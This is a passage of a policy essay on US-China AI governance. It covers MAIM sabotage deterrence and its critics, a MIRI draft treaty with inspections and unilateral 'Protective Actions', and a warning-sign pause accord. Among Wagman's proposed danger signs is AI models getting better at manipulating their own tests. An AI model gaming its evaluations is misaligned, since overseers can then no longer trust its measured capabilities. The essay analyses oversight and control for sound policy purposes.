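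A state would begin with spying and covert interference. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks and finally attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. They want governments to make the threats less dangerous by explaining in advance what would provoke sabotage, agreeing on inspections, and not fortifying their AI projects so heavily that only missiles could stop them.

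MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could answer a nuclear attack with one of its own. Under MAIM, however, a saboteur tries to stop an AI project before it succeeds, so the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that the threat might not deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, which is the situation Iklé called "tails we're even". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, and that doing so would reveal its intentions. That makes racing more expensive, but it does not make failure much worse than giving up. In the model above, with a prize worth 20 and detection after one period, the response would have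 to succeed at least 91% of the time to make cheating unprofitable.

Saboteurs also need to know what to hit and when. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals can't see each other's progress well enough. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence has this problem. They are right, but misjudging a rival's progress will do more harm if a government plans to attack based on that judgment.

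David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty, argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years, and that governments could agree on earlier warning lines if inspections gave them a better view. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. If neither could, an attack would risk war for little benefit.

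*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the more technical objection that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, which is what Armstrong and colleagues looked for in their race model. This claim is too strong, because every game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one Nash equilibrium. But an equilibrium would be little comfort if it involved each side sometimes attacking.

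States have sabotaged their rivals' weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes and Allied sabotage of Germany's wartime one. It says that a stable standoff would require each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. None of the precedents involved two major nuclear powers with roughly equal technology, and North Korea did acquire nuclear weapons.

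The threat might not last either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could slow both sides, but warns that better surveillance could make covert sabotage harder. If AI projects also became resistant to cyberattack, only missile strikes would be left. A US president might believe that Beijing would corrupt a training run, but doubt that it would bomb a data centre in Texas and risk nuclear war.

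Some RAND researchers want to make a rival's lead less frightening. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and they consider it dangerous in itself to believe that the first mover would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In the repeated game, resilience lowers T, the payoff from cheating. If T falls from 5 to 4, the patience needed with four-period detection falls from 0.84 to 0.76. Resilience would also make cheating less likely to win outright. However, it is hard to know how to prepare for a superintelligence that nobody has seen.

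### A draft treaty with force behind it

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, probably for decades. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members.

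A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could order an inspection, and the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions.

These deadlines are much shorter than those in older treaties; the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, allows ten days for an explanation. But 320,000 H100s working as efficiently as in the earlier example could pass 10^24 operations in just over two hours. That alone would probably not produce a dangerous model, since the same machines would need 90 days to reach 10^27. Large data centres would still need on-site inspectors who could have the machines switched off, and the draft provides for continuous monitoring.

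A more serious flaw in the inspection procedure is that the Council must approve special inspections by consensus, so at first China and the United States could each block inspections of their own suspected sites. This repeats the veto problem at the UN.

The draft partly gets around this by letting countries act alone. Any party with "credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. That party should try sanctions first unless time is short, publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone. The Council would review the action, and the other parties would promise not to treat it as aggression if it was justified.

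That promise is hard to believe. A government whose data centre had just been bombed would probably deny the charge and feel free to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The clause would be more credible against a small country that the United States and China both wanted to stop.

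Leaving the treaty would take 12 months' notice, four times as long as under the 1963 test ban. The departing country would have to destroy its large chip clusters or hand them over, and would remain open to attack if it then worked towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options that their draft leaves out:

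- Each country could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips.
- New chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences.
- Countries could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them.

The switches would act faster than any sanction. But hackers might get hold of them, and either government might use one during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

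Scher and colleagues admit that no government is now willing to sign their treaty, and that the United States would give up its lead by signing. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. A government that believed their account of the danger would have much less reason to cheat, because it would expect winning the race to be fatal. The enforcement clauses are for governments that don't believe that account, but those governments are also the least likely to sign.

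### Agreeing when to brake

Wagman, who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes a smaller bargain. She argues that two countries that will never trust each other should agree in advance on signs of danger, and on which work must slow or pause when they appear, rather than try to negotiate how fast AI may develop. Her examples of danger signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their own tests, sudden progress towards biological or cyber weapons, and unusual jumps in computing power. The pause would come before a dangerous capability existed, when progress towards it was outpacing the safeguards.

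Wagman accepts that verification will never be perfect. She wants cheating to be detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that keeping the agreement makes strategic sense, which is the same condition as in the repeated game. Her plan would require less of governments than the MIRI draft, because development could continue until a warning sign appeared. Both governments could sign it even if they disagreed about how likely a warning sign was.

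The temptation to cheat would be greatest when a warning sign appeared, just when the accord was supposed to restrain both countries. AI systems that had begun to do most AI research would be dangerous, but they would also be about to give their owner a large advantage. Warning signs are also easier to dispute than a count of chips. A company could argue about how much of its research AI really does, and its government would have a reason to agree. The two countries would need to decide how to measure these signs, and who would do it, before either was close to triggering one.

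Wagman also chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. The task force has no police, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere wary of them. This works well against countries that need foreign banks, but less well against large countries. In 2023, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the task force suspended Russia's membership but did not put Russia on either of its lists, although Ukraine had asked it to.

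### What would hold the United States to its side?

American writers mostly ask how to punish China for breaking an accord, but Beijing would want to know what it could do if the United States broke one. It could resume its own programme, but with far less computing power. It could also sabotage American data centres, though that would risk war.

Rare earths are probably China's best peaceful means of pressuring the United States. American officials soon returned to negotiations after China began requiring export licences for some rare earths in April 2025. Cutting supplies again could quickly hurt the United States, though it would not delete a forbidden model. China's leverage will weaken as other countries open mines and magnet factories, just as American control of chips weakens when China builds its own.

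Washington would also have to control its own companies, which the White House accord of September 2026 does not enable it to do. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Homeland Security Newswire adds that it does not change their commercial reasons to keep testing more powerful models. To back a promise to China, Washington would need a law that limited training runs and imposed penalties larger than the profit from breaking the limit. Such a law would be harder to abandon than an agreement signed only by the president, because only Congress could repeal it, though a president could still decline to enforce it.

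Third countries could add some pressure. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an article in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the members of the European Union admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept independent audits and testing before release. An American company that refused would lose customers, whatever the American government's position. But the rule would cover only models intended for sale abroad, so a laboratory could still train a forbidden model and use it internally or for the American government. Several of these countries also depend on American military protection, and Washington could threaten them with tariffs if they shut out American companies.
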